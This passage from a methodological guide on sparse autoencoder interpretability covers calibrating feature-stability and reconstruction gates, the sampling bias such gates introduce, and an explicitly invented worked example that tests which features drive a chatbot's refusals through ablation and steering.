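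The ranking depends heavily on the prompts used for scoring. On prompts designed to test subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, the top 5% of features included 55 of the 56 that Marks and colleagues had identified for this task. On general text, the ranking recovered only 4% of them. A researcher looking for features behind refusals should rank features on prompts that lead to refusals.

Sarkar and Deka's main result is about SAE width. With the threshold fixed, an SAE 64 times as wide had 15.6 times as many firing features but only 4.35 times as many causally active ones. They had pre-registered a check on this result, meaning that they set the criterion in advance. The number of causally active features had to grow less than tenfold for at least four of five thresholds:

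| Threshold, relative to the original | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in causally active features | 21.4 | 12.3 | 4.35 | 3.1 | 4.4 |

Only three met the criterion, and Sarkar and Deka report that the check failed. They argue that the pattern still holds at the original threshold and above, where real effects are easier to separate from noise. This is plausible, but it limits the finding to the highest-scoring features. In an appendix, they report growth of 4.0 to 4.7 for thresholds between 0.25 and 4 times the original, which is hard to reconcile with the growth of 12.3 at 0.3 times.

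The results failed two more pre-registered criteria. The number of causally active features varied by 44.5% between SAE designs, above the 20% limit. The correlation between how often a feature fires and whether it is causally active was 0.24, but Sarkar and Deka had expected at least 0.70.

### Calibrating a gate

A cosine threshold of 0.7 or an FVU threshold of 0.05 is useful only if it separates features whose causal results hold up from those whose results do not. To calibrate a gate, a researcher tests this directly on a sample of features:

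1. Choose the outcome that the gate should predict, such as whether a feature's ablation has the same effect as its match's.
2. Sample features from the whole range of scores, including ones that a likely threshold would reject.
3. Run the intervention on all of them.
4. Choose the threshold that best predicts the outcome, then fix it.
5. Measure its errors on new features and new prompts.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* follows this procedure for the cosine rule described earlier. Karl Li tried decoder and encoder thresholds in steps of 0.01 on the development setting, and the best pair, 0.96 and 0.71, predicted the outcome correctly for 2,505 of 2,560 matches. The table compares these thresholds with 0.7 for both in the other three settings:

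| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11, half width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted pairs that pass the output test, at 0.7 and 0.7 | 59% | 79% | 89% |
| Accepted pairs that pass, at 0.96 and 0.71 | 98% | 99.9% | 99% |
| Passing pairs wrongly rejected, at 0.96 and 0.71 | 17% | 6% | 4% |

Calibration barely changed the encoder threshold but raised the decoder threshold substantially. Far fewer bad matches passed the new thresholds, but some good ones also failed. These thresholds come from vision models and ReLU SAEs, so a study of a language model would need to repeat the calibration.

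Li also checked the test on altered copies of each SAE. In one copy, Li reordered the features and rescaled their encoder and decoder weights so that every contribution stayed the same. All 640 pairs passed, as they should have. The copies with shuffled encoders described earlier correctly failed. Checks like these can catch a programming error before it affects the thresholds.

The best threshold also depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose that accepting a bad feature costs A, rejecting a good one costs R, and a feature with a given score has a probability p of being good. Accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)A and rejecting it has an expected cost of pR, so accepting is better when

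p > A / (A + R)

If making a false causal claim is nine times as bad as rejecting a good feature, the gate should accept only features that are at least 90% likely to be good. For exploratory work, where the two errors may be equally bad, 50% is enough.

A small calibration sample can't justify a strict guarantee. By the same calculation as for cross-seed stability, a researcher would have to test 59 accepted features and see all of them pass to say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of accepted features are good.

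A reconstruction gate needs to be calibrated against a different outcome, such as whether ablating a feature has the same effect on the true activation as on the SAE's reconstruction of it. A researcher could train several SAEs on one layer with different reconstruction errors, ablate the same number of features from each, and find the error above which the two effects diverge. Content FVU, measured on the study's prompts, would be the natural score to calibrate. The threshold may vary between behaviours, since two residuals of the same size can have very different effects.

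### How gates bias the sample

Even a well-calibrated gate can make a study unrepresentative. Frequent features tend to have closer matches across seeds, so a stability gate removes more of the rare ones. Suppose that an SAE has 1,000 frequent and 1,000 rare features, and that 5% of each group influence some behaviour:

| | Influence the behaviour | Share that pass the gate | Influential features left |
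|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 50 | 90% | 45 |
| Rare | 50 | 30% | 15 |

Frequent and rare features are equally likely to influence the behaviour, but three quarters of the influential features that pass the gate are frequent. A researcher who looked only at these features might conclude that frequent features drive the behaviour.

Other rules add to this bias. Nourbakhsh and colleagues required each feature to be active on at least 100 prompts in one setting and to predict mistakes in at least two datasets. These rules sensibly avoid noise, but they exclude a feature that causes one unusual kind of error. Li's output test also favours some features over others. In most of his SAEs, the features that passed with all four matches reconstructed more variance than any of 200 random sets of the same size. The difference was less consistent at layer 11 of DINOv2 with half as many features.

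Rarely firing features may be the ones a causal study needs. In three of the four SAE designs that Sarkar and Deka tested, these features were more likely to be causally active, with rank correlations between firing rate and causal activity from −0.70 to −0.10. In the fourth, TopK, the correlation was +0.74. Because their causal-activity score only weakly predicts ablation effects, these figures justify checking for bias but don't show how large it is.

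One correction is to weight each accepted feature by the inverse of its group's pass rate. In the example, the 45 frequent features count as 45 / 0.9 = 50 and the 15 rare ones as 15 / 0.3 = 50, which recovers the true proportions. This works only if, within each group, stability is unrelated to influence on the behaviour. A researcher can check this by also running the causal tests on a random sample of rejected features. The study should report how many features each rule removed and how often those features fired.

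The bias matters most for negative conclusions. If no accepted feature affects refusals, the cause may still be among the rejected features or in the residual.

### A worked case

This example and its numbers are invented. A researcher wants to know which features make a chatbot refuse harmful requests. The SAE has a total FVU of 0.004 and a content FVU of 0.13. Their ratio implies that about 97% of the variance lies along the first principal component. The SAE would easily meet a total FVU cutoff of 0.05, although it misses 13% of the content variance.

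The researcher first replaces the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, and the refusal rate on 500 harmful requests falls from 90% to 86%. Most of the behaviour survives, but some of it may depend on the residual, the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so the researcher keeps the residual in place in all ablations. None of the three features under study points noticeably along the dominant component, so none is a tile.

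**Feature A** is labeled "malware" because its decoder direction has an absolute cosine of 0.96 with the difference between activations on malware requests and on ordinary ones. It has a close match in all eight retrained SAEs. But it fires on none of 500 malware requests, so ablating it there changes nothing. The signed cosine is −0.96, so the feature points away from malware. Steering with a negative strength makes the model refuse more harmless requests, and the effect is larger than that of matched controls.

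The steering result supports an edit claim about that vector. The results do not support the concept claim, because the feature does not detect malware. They also do not support a claim that the model uses this feature to refuse malware requests. The researcher should report the fired fraction of 0 out of 500 and the signed cosine, and describe the ablation as uninformative, not as evidence that the model ignores malware. Another feature may represent the concept, so the next step is to check which features fire on these requests.

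**Feature B** is labelled "cautious tone". Ablating it lowers the refusal rate by 9 percentage points, while none of 20 matched controls lowers it by more than 4. Its best match in another SAE has a decoder cosine of only 0.5, and ablating that match lowers the refusal rate by 1 point. However, Feature B and two of its neighbours span a plane that the other SAEs also contain. The average squared cosine between the planes is 0.95, compared with about 0.001 expected by chance in 2,048 dimensions. Setting the activation's position in the plane to its average lowers the refusal rate by 14 to 16 points in every SAE, compared with 2 points for random planes with similar variance.

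For feature B alone, the results support only an edit claim about its vector. Another seed would divide the plane differently, so nothing in the model justifies treating this feature as a unit. The plane supports a stronger edit claim because its effect recurs. If activity in the plane also distinguishes a cautious tone from other things, the plane becomes a candidate for a concept claim. The researcher should report the failed match alongside the results for the plane and should not present feature B's 9 points as the effect of "cautious tone".

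**Feature C** has the label "refusal". It fires on 96% of the harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones. Its match in another SAE has a decoder cosine c of 0.97, a code cosine ρ of 0.93 and a code-norm ratio r of 0.95, so

layer error = 1 + 0.95² − 2 × 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.93 = 0.19

This is below 0.25, but the later layers can magnify a small difference, so the researcher runs the output test as well. The output error is 0.21, which passes.

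Ablating feature C lowers the refusal rate from 90% to 72%, and ablating its match lowers it to 74%. Ablating any of 20 control features of similar frequency and size changes the rate by at most 4 points. Steering at one, two and four standard deviations raises the refusal rate on harmless requests from 2% to 9%, 24% and 51%, respectively. Graders rate 98% of the replies as coherent before the edits and at least 96% after them.

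These results strongly support the edit claim. They give the concept claim some support because the feature is selective and its effects go in the expected direction. But every SAE could have merged refusal with something that usually accompanies it, so the researcher still needs to test prompts where the two occur separately. Since SAEs with nearly random decoder directions can also score well on causal edits, a comparison with a frozen baseline would help show whether the effect depends on the learned direction.

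The mechanism claim is still unresolved. The model refuses 72% of the requests even when feature C is ablated, so the feature doesn't account for most refusals. The remaining refusals could come from other features or from the residual. The faithfulness score described earlier would measure how much of the behaviour is accounted for by feature C and a few other candidates together. To show that the model normally uses feature C to refuse, the researcher would also have to trace the feature's effect through the later layers and check that the ablation did not activate a different pathway.

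| | Edit claim | Concept claim | Mechanism claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | Yes, for negative steering | No | No |
| Feature B | Yes, for this vector only | No | No |
| Plane containing B | Yes, across seeds | Not yet tested | Not yet tested |
| Feature C | Yes, across seeds | Some support | Not established |

A short report on feature C could read: "Ablating this feature while keeping the SAE's residual lowered the refusal rate on 500 harmful requests from 90% to 72%. Ablating its match from another seed lowered the rate to 74%, and ablating any of 20 matched controls lowered it by at most 4 points." The report should also give the content FVU on those 500 requests, the number of features examined before choosing this one, and the rules used to exclude the others.
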